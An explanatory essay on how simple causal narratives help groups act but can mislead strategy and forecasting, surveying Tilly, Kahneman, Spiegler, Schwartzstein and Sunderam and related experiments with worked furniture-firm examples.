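# Simple narratives in strategy and forecasting: how they help people act and what they hide

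## What a simple narrative is and what it leaves out

A simple narrative explains a situation by one main cause and implies what to do about it. Managers use simple narratives to set strategy, and forecasters use them to argue for a view of the future. Sociologists, psychologists and economists study them because they can help a group agree and act, but can also keep it from noticing other causes, the role of chance, and better courses of action.

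Sales at an imaginary office furniture firm fall in the spring, and after a week of meetings the managers settle on one sentence: "Our competitor's lower price took our customers." The sentence is very useful to them. The heads of sales, production and finance came in with different worries and now agree on the problem. They also have the outline of a plan, which is to match the price or give customers a reason to pay more. And the managing director can repeat the sentence to two hundred employees, who will understand it immediately.

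But the managers' narrative leaves out a lot. Deliveries ran late in the same months, and some customers may have left because of that. The late deliveries and the competitor's lower price may also have worked together, since a customer whose desks arrive on time may never check other firms' prices. By bad luck, one large buyer that usually orders in April put its order off until June. And nobody has looked at the other furniture makers that faced the same low price and lost no customers. If a lower price were enough by itself to take customers away, those firms should have lost some too.

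### The basic terms

A *narrative*, or story, links events by cause and effect and implies what will happen or what to do. "The competitor cut its price in March and our sales fell in April" only records two events, but replacing "and" with "so" makes it a narrative by claiming that the first event caused the second.

A *single-cause story* is a narrative that gives one factor nearly all the credit or blame for an outcome, as in "the company succeeded because of its chief executive". The factor often does matter, but less than the story implies. Chief executives, for example, affect a firm's success far less than most business stories suggest. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, a chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman puts the correlation between a firm's success and the quality of its chief executive at 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relationship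 and 1 a perfect one. He calls this a very generous estimate. At that correlation, if many pairs of similar firms were compared, the firm with the better chief executive would be the more successful one in about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

A *rival explanation* is a different account of the same facts that would lead to a different forecast or decision. "Customers left because our deliveries were late" is a rival to the price story because it would lead the managers to examine deliveries instead of prices. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), a survey of research on how people reason about causes, gives the example of a worker who blames a low bonus on too little effort when the real cause is a hostile manager. The worker will then fail to look for a better job. The survey also describes "explaining away", in which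 people who learn of one plausible cause for an outcome put less weight on the others. This is often sensible, but it also gives the first explanation raised in a meeting an advantage over later ones.

A *causal diagram* is a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects, and it lets people write a narrative down exactly. An arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first may change the second while everything else stays fixed. One of the survey's examples is a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign for holiday sales that might have happened anyway. The firm's diagram has one arrow, from advertising to sales. A rival diagram has two, one from the holiday season to advertising and another from the season to sales. Both fit a record in which advertising and sales rise together each December, but under the second the firm could cancel the campaign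 and sell just as much. (Such diagrams come with exact rules, from which economists can work out what a person with the wrong diagram will come to believe.)

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs across all similar cases. If 12 of the last 40 furniture makers that were undercut by a competitor lost a tenth of their sales, the base rate of such a loss is 30%, regardless of the story each of the 12 told about its loss.

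*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A sales manager who calls many deals "70% likely" is well calibrated if about 70% of them close. To check this, someone has to write the probabilities down beforehand, because people misremember them. Kahneman describes a study in which the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to give probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and Russia in 1972. After the visits, the same people tried to recall their answers. They exaggerated the probabilities they had given to events that happened, and wrongly remembered having always thought the other events unlikely.

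### When leaving things out does harm

Every explanation leaves something out, but a simplification is still useful if it keeps the causes that matter for the decision at hand. It becomes misleading when it omits a cause that would change that decision.

By this test, the same sentence can be useful for one decision and misleading for another. If the furniture firm's finance director is deciding whether the firm needs a loan to pay this month's wages, the price story does no harm, because the money is missing whatever the reason. But the story can mislead managers who are deciding whether to cut prices by a tenth. If late deliveries drove most of the customers away, the cut will reduce the firm's revenue by a tenth on every order it still gets, and customers will keep leaving.

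Reid Hastie, a behavioural scientist writing for Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a similar trap in explaining success. A business owner attributes the company's success to grit and hard work, and so plans to expand. But the company may also have done well because its competitors were inept. The owner's story might be mostly right about the past and good for morale, but relying on it to expand could be disastrous, because the owner hasn't asked what happens if competent competitors enter the market.

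People can't tell which sort of simplification they have by examining the story alone. The price story leaves out the late deliveries, and the owner's story leaves out the inept competitors. To find such causes, people have to ask what else could have produced the same facts.

### Tilly's standard stories

Later writers on this problem build on two statements of it. One comes from Charles Tilly, an American sociologist who spent his career studying strikes, revolutions and the formation of states. Tilly called the ordinary way of explaining social events the "standard story". In a standard story, a few characters want things, act on those wants, and so bring about the outcome.

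Tilly thought this a poor picture of how most social change comes about. Hogan (2004), in *Charles Tilly Takes Three Giant Steps from Structure toward Process*, quotes his view that most social processes involve causes that are "indirect, incremental, unintended, collective, and/or mediated by the nonhuman environment". Tilly returned to the subject in the book *Why?* (2006). According to the summary in AcaWiki's *Why?*, he held that stories almost always exclude six things. The furniture firm could be missing any of them:

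| What stories usually exclude | What it might be at the furniture firm |
|---|---|
| Several causes at once | The price cut and the late deliveries came in the same months |
| Gradual effects | The range has looked a little more dated each year |
| Effects of the environment | A flood closed the main road to the warehouse for two weeks |
| Mistakes | A clerk sent customers last year's catalogue, with the wrong prices |
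| Unintended consequences | Managers saved money on warehouse staff, which made deliveries late |
| Feedback | Lower sales led shops to display fewer of the firm's desks, which lowered sales again |

Malcolm Gladwell's review of *Why?*, excerpted in *Our reasons for giving reasons*, discusses the sociologist Francesca Polletta's research on the civil-rights sit-ins in the United States. Polletta kept hearing stories that described the protests as spontaneous and left out the part played by civil-rights organisations, teachers and churches. Someone who relied on those stories to repeat the success would wait for the right mood rather than start by building an organisation.

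Tilly argued that people keep explaining things this way because giving reasons is partly a way of managing relations with other people. Labaree (2025), in *Tilly*, sets out the four kinds of reason that *Why?* distinguishes. Conventions are stock phrases that nobody examines closely ("spring is always slow"). Codes appeal to a rule ("we closed that account under our credit policy"). Stories give causes in a form that anyone can follow, usually with some praise or blame. Technical accounts give causes in a form that specialists can check. The managing director who tells the staff about the competitor's price is giving them a story, partly to assure them that the fault lies outside the firm. The story can reassure them even if it is a bad analysis of the sales figures.

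*Tilly on moving through history* (2016) quotes the argument in its most compact form, from Tilly's *Roads From Past to Future*: "narrative is the friend of communication, the enemy of explanation". This seems too strong as a general rule. Tilly was mainly writing about processes like industrialisation, which take generations and involve millions of people who never meet. Smaller events sometimes depend on one person's choice. If the purchasing manager at the firm's largest customer moved the account to save money, the standard story is correct about that customer.

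Tilly proposed that teachers offer students what he called "superior stories", which Hogan describes as a way to prepare them to question conventional wisdom. Castañeda (2009), in *Charles Tilly*, reports that in later books Tilly preferred these stories to purely technical explanations, even though he had the statistical training to write technical ones. So Tilly seems to have objected to what standard stories usually leave out rather than to stories altogether.

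### Taleb's narrative fallacy and Kahneman's account of a good story

The other statement comes from *The Black Swan* (2007), in which Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability, named the "narrative fallacy". His definition, as quoted on LessWrong's *narrative fallacy* page, concerns people's limited ability to look at a sequence of facts without weaving an explanation into it or forcing "a logical link, an arrow of relationship" upon it. Taleb grants that explanations tie facts together and make them easier to remember, but he thinks they do harm when they also strengthen people's impression that they understand the facts.

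Kahneman built on Taleb's idea by describing the explanations people find compelling. They are simple and concrete, and they give talent, stupidity and intentions a larger role than luck. They focus on a few striking events that happened and ignore the countless events that could have happened but didn't.

Kahneman uses the story of Google as an example. Two graduate students found a better way to search the Internet, raised money, made a series of good decisions, and within a few years owned one of the most valuable companies in America. A year after founding it, they were willing to sell for less than $1 million, but the buyer thought the price was too high. People like to include that stroke of luck when they tell the story, but Kahneman argues that mentioning it makes it easier to overlook all the others, such as the fact that no competing firm happened to come up with a brilliant innovation.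 He adds that a coherent story is easier to build when one knows little, because there are fewer pieces to fit together.

Kahneman then proposes that an explanation is good if it would have made the event predictable. No story of Google's rise passes this test, he argues, because no story can include everything that might have stopped it. Some good explanations also fail this demanding test. Engineers can establish why a bridge fell down even though nobody could have predicted the collapse. What they learn still helps with the next bridge, which suggests a milder test of whether an explanation improves predictions about similar cases. The Google story does badly on this test too, insofar as luck decided the outcome, because, as Kahneman puts it, the more luck was involved, the less there is to learn.

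Tilly and Kahneman agree that stories give too much weight to what people intended, but they differ over what stories leave out. For Tilly, it is mostly other causes, which more investigation can uncover, so the furniture firm can look for them in its delivery records. For Kahneman, it is mainly chance. If sales fell partly because one buyer happened to order in June, there is no deeper cause to find and nothing to fix, and the managers should expect some recovery and be less sure of any explanation.

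### Simple stories can be true

A simple story can still be true. The explanation "Sailors got scurvy because their food lacked vitamin C" has a single cause, and it is correct. In a passage that Labaree quotes, Tilly warned educated readers in particular against assuming that popular reasons "peddle inferior, ignorant, and excessively simplified versions" of what experts say.

A causal story can make people's judgments more accurate. In a well-known puzzle, people estimate how likely it is that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. Many guess far too high because they neglect the base rate, the small share of tested women who have the disease. Ambuehl and colleagues cite an experiment in which Krynski and Tenenbaum (2007) attributed the false alarms to harmless cysts that also show up on the scan. People given this explanation were less prone to neglect the base rate.

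Stories can also be evidence against a theory. Gelman and Basbøll (2014), in *When do stories work?*, argue that a story is useful for developing and judging theories when it is anomalous, meaning that existing models don't explain it well, and immutable, meaning that its details are well established. Suppose the furniture firm's sales team traces one lost customer and finds from the invoices that the customer now pays more to another supplier that delivers on time. This case is enough to show that price doesn't explain every lost customer, though not why the others left, and the managers can't easily reinterpret an invoice.

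Two questions remain. When does a story improve what people do, and how much does it reduce their accuracy? An answer to one doesn't settle the other. A firm whose managers have argued for months might gain from almost any shared account that gets them to act, even a partly wrong one, and a correct analysis that nobody can remember may change nothing. To answer the first question, researchers have to compare how people act with and without a shared story. To answer the second, they have to compare the forecasts and explanations people draw from stories with what happened.

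## How a story built from true facts can mislead

A story can mislead people even if every fact in it is true. The facts may be in the wrong causal order, or there may be so many possible stories that one of them was bound to fit. Economists have a theory about each of these errors, and psychologists have a theory about why people rely on stories.

### True facts in the wrong causal order

In *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, Spiegler (2016) treats a person's story as a causal diagram. The person has accurate statistics about which things occur together, but uses the diagram's arrows to predict what an action will achieve.

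Suppose the furniture firm sells through 40 shops, and its salesperson visits 20 of them. Half of the visited shops order desks, and so do half of the others, because the visits have no effect on orders. Some managers are friendly to the salesperson, but only at visited shops that were going to order anyway.

| Number of shops | Visited (a) | Friendly (z) | Ordered (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
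| 10 | Yes | No | No |
| 10 | No | No | Yes |
| 10 | No | No | No |

The sales director concludes from these records that visits make shops friendly and friendly shops order, so the company should visit more shops. It is true that only visited shops are friendly and that every friendly shop ordered, but the director has one arrow backwards. The director's diagram is a → z → y. The true diagram is a → z ← y, because a visit and a planned order together make a manager friendly.

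To see what the director will expect, write 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the director's diagram, visits affect orders only through friendliness, so the chance of an order is

P(y=1 | a) = Σ P(z | a) × P(y=1 | z)

where Σ means adding up the results for friendly shops (z = 1) and unfriendly ones (z = 0). All the friendly shops ordered. Of the 30 unfriendly shops, 10 ordered, which is 1/3. Half of the visited shops are friendly and none of the others are, so the director calculates:

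- with a visit: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3
- without a visit: 0 × 1 + 1 × 1/3 = 1/3

The director therefore expects a visit to double the chance of an order, when the true chance is 1/2 either way.

The error comes from using 1/3 as the chance of an order for every unfriendly shop. None of the visited unfriendly shops ordered, but half of the unvisited ones did, so the correct formula keeps a in the last term, as P(y=1 | z, a). The chance of an order is then 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2 with a visit and 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 without one.

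Another story can turn the same records into the opposite advice. Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, use data with these proportions in their experiments, and one of their stories would run like this at the furniture firm: "When a shop is unfriendly, a visit always loses the order, so we should visit fewer shops." This is also factually correct. It implies that visits and friendliness each affect orders directly (a → y ← z), and the formula becomes

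P(y=1 | a) = Σ P(z) × P(y=1 | a, z)

A quarter of all the shops are friendly, so a believer expects 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/4 of visited shops to order. The records contain no friendly unvisited shops, so the believer has to guess how often those would order. Depending on the guess, the expected share of unvisited shops that order is between 3/8 and 5/8, which is always higher than 1/4.

The firm could avoid both mistakes by counting the orders from visited and unvisited shops. But sometimes nobody has these figures in one place. The sales team's notes might list visits and friendliness, while a customer file lists friendliness and orders. Spiegler shows that a simple method of filling gaps in incomplete records can produce this kind of false belief. A manager who joined the two files through friendliness would get 2/3 and 1/3.

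Acting on the story can also make it look stronger. Suppose the firm now visits 36 of the 40 shops. Half of them order, as do two of the four unvisited shops. There are now 22 unfriendly shops, only two of which ordered, so the director expects orders from 9% of unvisited shops, compared with 55% of visited ones. The director's estimate for visited shops is now close to the actual 50%, but stopping the visits looks disastrous.

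An early version of Spiegler's paper gives a medical example of the same reversal of cause and effect. A patient takes a medicine that has side effects and does nothing for the disease, but it raises the level of a chemical in the blood. Recovery also raises that level. The patient thinks the chemical causes recovery, so keeps taking the medicine.

Kfir Eliaz and Spiegler, in *A Model of Competing Narratives* (2020), assume that people choose the most hopeful of the available stories, meaning the one that leads them to expect the greatest benefit. The sales director's story would appeal to the firm because it leads the firm to expect orders from two-thirds of visited shops. Ambuehl and colleagues describe economists' work on wrong causal diagrams as still largely theoretical, because testing has only begun.

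The same approach can explain some political scapegoating. *False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (Eliaz, Galperti and Spiegler, 2022) gives an example in which one coalition never taxes wealth, so inequality tends to rise when it governs. A rival coalition points to this correlation and promises to reduce inequality by keeping the first coalition out of office. The rival doesn't adopt the unpopular tax either, but it gets credit for fighting inequality.

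More careful listeners can still be misled, though less easily. In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) imagine listeners who accept a causal claim only when the data rule out every rival diagram. These listeners would reject the sales director's story. If visits worked only through friendliness, unfriendly shops would order equally often with or without a visit, but they don't.

Suppose a business school wants an employee to believe that an MBA raises pay, when in fact it doesn't. Ability and social skills both raise pay and make people more likely to take an MBA, while job experience raises pay separately. The school draws the employee's attention to experience. The employee finds that experience and MBAs are unrelated in general, but related among people on the same pay. If MBAs, experience and pay were the only factors, this pattern could arise only if MBAs and experience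 both affected pay. The employee concludes that the MBA raises pay, because nobody has mentioned ability or social skills.

To correct this belief, an employer has to bring up both. If the employer mentions only ability, the employee will still see that MBAs and pay are correlated among equally able people, and will still think that one causes the other. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that a speaker can often convince someone of a causal link, even a false one, by mentioning one or two well-chosen factors, but can remove that belief only by revealing every common cause. So a manager who finds that one rival explanation doesn't fully account for a correlation still has weak grounds for calling it causal.

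### Stories chosen after the facts are known

The sales director had plenty of data but was wrong about what caused what. People with only a few observations face a different problem, which is that many stories will fit those observations.

In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) assume that people adopt the story with the best *fit*, meaning the one that would make the observed facts most probable if it were true.

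Suppose a firm has three bad years followed by three good ones, and people say, "The new chief executive turned it round." If this means the firm was certain to do badly before the chief executive arrived and certain to do well afterwards, the six results had a probability of 1. If each year was instead a matter of luck, like a coin flip, the probability of these exact results was (1/2)^6, or 1/64. Someone who judges the two explanations only by how well they fit the results will greatly prefer the one about the chief executive.

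But nobody told that story until the results were known. If each of a firm's six annual results were a coin flip, there would be 64 equally likely records. Ten of them would have exactly one turning point, because the change can come after any of the first five years and can be for better or worse. So about 16% of firms whose results were pure luck would seem to need a story about what changed. People would praise somebody for a recovery in half of those cases and blame somebody for a decline in the other half.

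A fairer comparison accounts for this freedom. If a turning-point story could have been told about any of the ten records, and all ten were equally likely, the probability of this particular record under "there was a turning point" is 1/10. That is 6.4 times the 1/64 probability under luck, rather than 64 times. Suppose a board started out thinking there was a 5% chance of a real turning point and a 95% chance of luck. It would end up 77% sure that the turning point was real if it used the factor of 64, but only 25% sure if it used 6.4.

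The factor of 64 would be right if someone had predicted all six results in advance. The chief executive's arrival date limits the story somewhat, since the new chief executive couldn't have caused a recovery two years earlier. But most firms change something every year, so if the recovery had come earlier, people might have credited a new catalogue or warehouse.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam use the example of an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor has to predict whether the sixth will succeed, and initially considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. In truth, the same rate applied to all five start-ups. The entrepreneur, who wants the investment, says that something changed after the second failure and that only the last three start-ups are relevant.

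| | Same success rate throughout (true) | New success rate after two failures (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the five results | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| Forecast for the sixth start-up | 57% | 80% |

The false story fits five times better, so the investor adopts it and becomes much too optimistic. Part of its advantage comes from the entrepreneur's choice of date. If the investor averages over the four possible dates for the change, the probability of the results under the false story falls from 8.3% to 3.8%. This is still more than twice the probability under the true account, so averaging reduces the problem here but doesn't remove it. The investor would also have to ask how often entrepreneurs' success rates suddenly change.

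Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners don't invent stories of their own and don't allow for the speaker having already seen the results. The second assumption may be less harsh than it sounds, since even social scientists have trouble making that allowance. Experimental economists only recently began registering their hypotheses before collecting data.

False stories are especially persuasive when outcomes are mostly random, as in financial markets, because every particular sequence is improbable under the true account. More data may not help, since a longer record gives a speaker more points at which to claim that everything changed.

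However, a story that fits the facts well can change people's beliefs only so much, because it makes those facts unsurprising, and unsurprising facts give people little reason to change their minds. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a basketball player who makes one free throw. Nobody can use this to show that the player is the next LeBron James. If only players that good made free throws, successful ones would be extremely rare, and they aren't. Competition between persuaders strengthens this effect, because each needs a story that fits at least as well as the others', and the best-fitting stories tend to leave people believing roughly what they believed before.

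### Why people use stories at all

An investor who thinks about start-ups in this way can list the possible outcomes and calculate with them. In many decisions, people can't list all the outcomes or give them probabilities, which is called radical uncertainty. Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett argue in *Conviction Narrative Theory* that people facing it use stories instead of probabilities.

In one of their examples, the chief executive of a toaster company is deciding whether to start making blenders. The executive could assign a 40% chance that the engineers will fail, a 35% chance that they will succeed but the marketing will fail, and a 25% chance that the blender will succeed. But the company has never designed a blender, so it is unclear why the first figure should be 40% rather than 20% or 70%. The list also leaves out competitors who might enter the market and regulators who might block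 the product. In other cases the situation changes, as when a virus mutates, so past frequencies are a poor guide.

According to the theory, people in this position go through four steps:

1. **Explanation.** The chief executive considers different accounts of the company, such as "we are innovative" or "we have become complacent", and adopts the one that feels right given the evidence. People judge this using rules of thumb, such as preferring simple explanations.
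2. **Simulation.** The chief executive uses that account to imagine what would happen if the company made blenders. People usually imagine one future for each option instead of averaging over many.
3. **Emotional evaluation.** If the imagined future is exciting, the chief executive is drawn towards it. If it causes anxiety, the chief executive avoids it.
4. **Communication.** The chief executive tells parts of the story to colleagues, to persuade them and coordinate their work. They may change the story and pass it on.

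The emotions also help people stick to a decision whose benefits will take years to appear, which can go well or badly. *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty* (Tuckett and Nikolic, 2017) distinguishes two states of mind. People in an "integrated" state stay committed but remain open to bad news and to changing course if necessary, while those in a "divided" state shut out their doubts until events force them to notice.

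In *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought*, Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett answered the 27 commentaries by other researchers that appeared with their theory. Almost everyone agreed that stories matter in decisions, and the main dispute was about radical uncertainty.

Several commentators thought that probabilities still apply, because uncertainty is a matter of degree and people with little evidence rely more on their prior beliefs. The neuroscientist Karl Friston suggested that the whole theory could be rewritten in terms of probabilities. Johnson and colleagues reply that people might produce a number if pressed, but they would be making it up, and it would have little to do with how they behave. They quote the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of such things as a European war or the price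 of copper in twenty years' time. They add that people can judge one event more likely than another without using numbers, just as someone who glances at two bags of marbles can tell which has more black ones without knowing how many are in either.

This shows that people can get by without probabilities, but not that probabilities would be useless to them. A made-up estimate of 40% may still be useful if the forecaster is well calibrated. People can check a forecaster's calibration on questions that come up repeatedly in similar forms, but they can hardly check it on a company's only attempt to make a blender.

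Greco (2023), a philosopher, accuses Johnson and colleagues of a double standard. They criticise probability theory for failing at "grand-world" problems, where nobody has yet narrowed down the possibilities, but praise their own theory for handling "small-world" problems, where someone has. A chief executive who has narrowed the question to "innovative or complacent?" could also give each answer a probability. In their reply, Johnson and colleagues concede that they cannot explain in detail how people come up with stories, but suggest that people take many of them from their families and society. So Greco seems right that stories have no clear advantage here, since both approaches need someone to supply the possibilities first.

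Other critics accept that people use stories but doubt that they settle on one. Breithaupt, Hicks, Hiskes and colleagues (2023) adapt Johnson and colleagues' example of a widow who hears a noise downstairs at night. In their version, the noise could be a burglar or her lover, and if she commits to the wrong story she will attack her lover or embrace a burglar. They cite research on reading which suggests that people keep several versions of a story in mind, and they argue that this is also safer when a situation is changing quickly. Johnson and colleagues agree that people who commit to a story can end up refusing to change it, but they see commitment as necessary for decisions that take a long time to carry out.

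The psychologist Nick Chater (2023) suggests that people may make up stories in the moment to justify their actions to themselves and others. He points out that readers often miss large holes in a plot, which would be odd if coherent stories were the building blocks of thought. Johnson and colleagues accept that people often do this, but argue that stored beliefs about causes plainly guide action too, as when someone who knows that bees sting avoids a beehive.

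The simulation step could also mislead because imagining an event makes it seem more likely, whether or not people want it to happen (Enz and Tamir, 2023). In the experiments, people were more likely to choose a snack if the researchers had assigned them to imagine eating it. A chief executive who pictures the blender launch in detail may therefore become more confident without learning anything new.

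### What the theories predict

Spiegler's formula has no adjustable numbers, so it makes exact predictions. In a case like the 40 shops, the sales director's story should lead people to choose more visits than the records justify, and the opposite story should lead to fewer. Neither story should have any effect if friendliness is unrelated to visits and orders. Under Eliaz and Spiegler's assumption, people who hear both stories will adopt the more hopeful one.

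Researchers can test Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory by calculating how well each story fits the data and seeing which one people adopt. The theory predicts that people will prefer a false story to a true one whenever the false one fits better. It also predicts that they will find a turning point equally convincing whether the speaker predicted it or picked it out afterwards, and that their beliefs will end up closer to where they began when several persuaders compete.

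Conviction Narrative Theory is harder to test because its proponents aim to explain how people decide and doubt that any theory can predict what people will choose under radical uncertainty. But parts of it could still be proved wrong. If people imagine one future per option, their choices should follow how they feel about that future. If Breithaupt and colleagues are right, people will instead hedge against the other stories they have in mind. And if stories only justify choices, giving people a different story before they decide shouldn't change what they do.

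Experiments can test many of these predictions, but they may prompt people to think in ways they wouldn't at work. Researchers have therefore also interviewed people who make such decisions for a living, including fund managers. But Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that people in interviews may be giving reasons they thought of after deciding.

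## Experiments on which stories people believe and remember

The sales director in the furniture example drew the wrong conclusion from accurate records. Charles and Kendall gave records with the same proportions to about 1,500 Americans online and 103 students at the London School of Economics to see how many would make the same mistake.

The researchers took out the shops and desks so that nobody could rely on what they already knew about selling. Each participant saw a table of 16 rows, each listing a choice (blue or green), a symbol (a triangle or a hash sign) and a result (on or off). Blue stood for a visit, the triangle for a friendly manager, and "on" for an order. Half of the blue rows and half of the green rows ended in "on", so the choice made no difference.

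Participants then set a slider to show how often they would choose blue. They earned a dollar if the result was "on", minus a penalty that grew the further the slider was from 50%, so the best setting was 50%. Next they read a story, which came with a warning that it might not be useful. They then set the slider again with the table still in view.

Some people read a neutral version of the sales director's story, that the triangle appears only with blue and always comes with "on", so they should choose blue more often. Charles and Kendall call this a "chain" story, after the shape of its diagram. Other people read the opposite story, that blue never produces "on" when the symbol is a hash, so they should choose green more often. This is a "collider" story, because two arrows in its diagram meet at the result.

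According to Spiegler's formula, someone who fully believes the chain story should choose blue 75% of the time, and a believer in the collider story should do so between 22% and 41% of the time. People's choices shifted in both predicted directions, but by less than the formula implies. On average, readers of the chain story chose blue 18 percentage points more often than readers of the collider story. The London students behaved very similarly, although two-thirds of them were graduate students. So did people in an earlier version of the experiment, which labelled the columns as a manager's action, an employee's action and the firm's profits.

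Some people will follow almost any advice, so Charles and Kendall also showed participants a table whose three columns were unrelated, with a chain story describing a pattern that the table plainly didn't contain. Even so, 47% of the online participants and 27% of the London students moved towards blue. Leaving these people out hardly changed the effect of the stories on the original table.

The chain story also worked when believing it led to worse choices. Another 500 people saw a table in which green led to "on" two-thirds of the time and blue one-third, which made 25% blue the best setting. After reading the chain story, many chose blue more than half the time.

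### The stories people make up themselves

Most participants seem to have had a story of their own before they read one. On the first try, only a quarter of the online group set the slider close to 50%. Half leaned towards blue and a quarter towards green.

These first settings largely determined how far a story moved people. Those who already leaned toward a story's conclusion barely moved, while those who leaned the other way moved by 21 points, whichever story they read. So the two stories were about equally persuasive, and the chain story only looked stronger because more people had already thought of something like it.

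To directly observe the stories people construct themselves, Charles and Kendall asked 201 other people to study the tables and write advice for future participants. The writers bid to have their advice shown, and the winners earned 2.5 cents for every reader who found it helpful.

| Advice | Original table | Table with unrelated columns |
|---|---|---|
| Chain story, choose blue | 14.5% | 1.5% |
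| Choose blue, no explanation | 11.5% | 18% |
| Collider story, choose green | 2% | 0% |
| Choose green, no explanation | 8.5% | 5% |
| Correct: colour makes no difference | 37% | 48% |
| Other or mixed | 1% | 0.5% |
| No usable advice | 25.5% | 27% |

About half of the usable advice on the original table falsely implied that colour affected the result. This figure should be treated with caution because it includes people who recommended a colour without saying why. A third of the usable advice on the table with unrelated columns implied the same thing, although that table had no pattern to misread. About a fifth of the usable advice on the original table spelled out a false causal story. These stories almost disappeared when the columns were unrelated, so people seem to need some real correlation to base them on.

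The people who wrote chain stories believed them. They followed their own advice and were, on average, more certain than those who gave correct advice. When 401 new participants read the winning entries, those given chain stories chose blue more often than those given correct advice, and participants rated both kinds as helpful. So a false story can spread even if everyone involved is trying to help.

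Charles and Kendall suggest that chains may appeal to people because they start from one cause and because they are easier to think through, as each step involves only two things. In a separate test, 200 people thought up real-life examples of both structures and rated chains as slightly easier.

### When people hear two stories

Charles and Kendall found that people who hear competing stories mix them, whereas Eliaz and Spiegler, like Schwartzstein and Sunderam, assume that people adopt one. Participants who read both the chain and the collider story chose settings between those of people who had read only one. Others read the chain story next to a summary of how often each colour led to "on", with a recommendation to choose 50%. They also chose settings in between, even though the summary was enough to determine the best one.

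In one version, about 500 participants also stated how likely each story was to be true. They gave both stories in a pair some probability in 92% of cases. The two probabilities added up to more than 100% in 40% of cases, so people weren't treating this as an exact calculation. On real topics, such as whether arming citizens makes the public safer, 200 Democrats and Republicans gave some weight to both stories in 94% of their answers. But the question was how often each story applied, and someone could reasonably think that both apply sometimes.

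This suggests that a manager who answers a false story with a true one should expect to weaken it rather than replace it.

Mixing is only possible if people can choose something in between, which voters in a referendum and boards deciding whether to buy a company can't do. Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, studied such either-or choices in a laboratory, and their participants did much better.

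Participants decided how much money to invest by picking one of two advisers. Each adviser had a causal diagram linking the investment, the payoff and two counters, and recommended the amount that would be best if that diagram were correct. Participants could open any of 18 charts showing which of these rose and fell together, but nobody told them which charts to look at or how to use them.

If an adviser claimed that the investment affected the payoff only by changing the yellow counter, one useful check was to chart whether investment and payoff were still related among cases with the same counter reading. The same kind of check would have exposed the sales director's story.

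About three-fifths of the participants used the charts well enough to reject every kind of wrong diagram in the experiment. Another fifth noticed a contradiction only if it showed up in a chart of two variables, with no third variable held fixed. The remaining fifth didn't use the charts consistently. Tripling the payments, to as much as $90 in some cases, didn't change these results.

People did this without much calculation. They worked out where the two diagrams differed on which variables should be related, and opened the charts that could show which diagram was right. Few looked at the chart of investment against payoff, from which they could have estimated the best amount to invest directly.

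Several differences between the experiments could explain why these participants did so much better than those who read about triangles and hashes. Ambuehl and Thysen note that little money was at stake in the other experiment, but higher payments made no difference in their own, so money may not be the main reason. Their participants also had ready-made charts instead of rows of raw data, and always had two explicit diagrams to compare. I suspect the comparison matters a lot because it helps people see where to look, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

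The same experiment tested whether people choose the most hopeful story. In one part, Ambuehl and Thysen withheld the diagrams and charts, so participants could judge the advisers only by what they promised. Two-thirds cautiously picked the option with the better worst case, and one-third picked the adviser who promised the most.

Many in this last group seem to have misunderstood the offer. Each adviser stated what participants would earn by following either recommendation if that adviser was right, so participants had to look at the other adviser's figures to see what they would earn if the adviser they followed was wrong. When Ambuehl and Thysen listed the good and bad outcomes of each option together, only a tenth still followed the adviser who promised the most. So hopefulness explains little here, though it might explain more in politics, where people often want a story to be true for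 reasons other than money.

### Advisers who move the date

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) had participants make up stories to persuade each other. An adviser and an investor both saw whether an imaginary company had succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. Both knew that the company had changed its chief executive once in that time, and that its chance of success had been constant before the change and constant after it. But the investor didn't know when the change happened or what the two chances were.

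The adviser sent the investor a story with three parts: the date of the change, the chance of success under the old chief executive, and the chance under the new one. The investor then estimated the company's current chance of success and earned more for being accurate. A third of the advisers earned more if this estimate was accurate, a third if it was high, and a third if it was low. Investors knew about these three types of adviser but not which type they had.

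An adviser who wants a high estimate could exaggerate the new chief executive's success rate, but the investor can compare the claim with the record. Suppose the company succeeded in one of the first three years, all of the next three, and two of the last four. The table shows how well three stories would fit this record, using success rates from an example by Barron and Fries.

| Story | Date of change | Success rate before | Success rate after | Probability of this exact record |
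|---|---|---|---|---|
| True account | After year 6 | 66% | 50% | 0.14% |
| Exaggerated rate, true date | After year 6 | 66% | 72% | 0.09% |
| Exaggerated rate, false date | After year 3 | 33% | 72% | 0.22% |

If the adviser keeps the true date, the exaggeration makes the story fit worse than the truth. But if the adviser moves the date back to year 3, the new chief executive gets credit for three more successes. This leaves the old one with a poor record, so the adviser lowers the earlier success rate to match. The false story then fits about 1.6 times better than the true account.

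Advisers did roughly this. Those who wanted a high estimate gave the new chief executive a higher success rate and the old one a lower rate, while those who wanted a low estimate did the reverse. The investor's payment didn't depend on the old chief executive, so that part of the story served only to make the rest believable.

Advisers persuaded investors even when the investors knew that the advisers had no extra information. Barron and Fries (2025), in *Narrative Persuasion 3*, a plan for further experiments, put the average shift in this condition at 4.8 percentage points. This is modest, but a fully rational investor wouldn't have moved at all.

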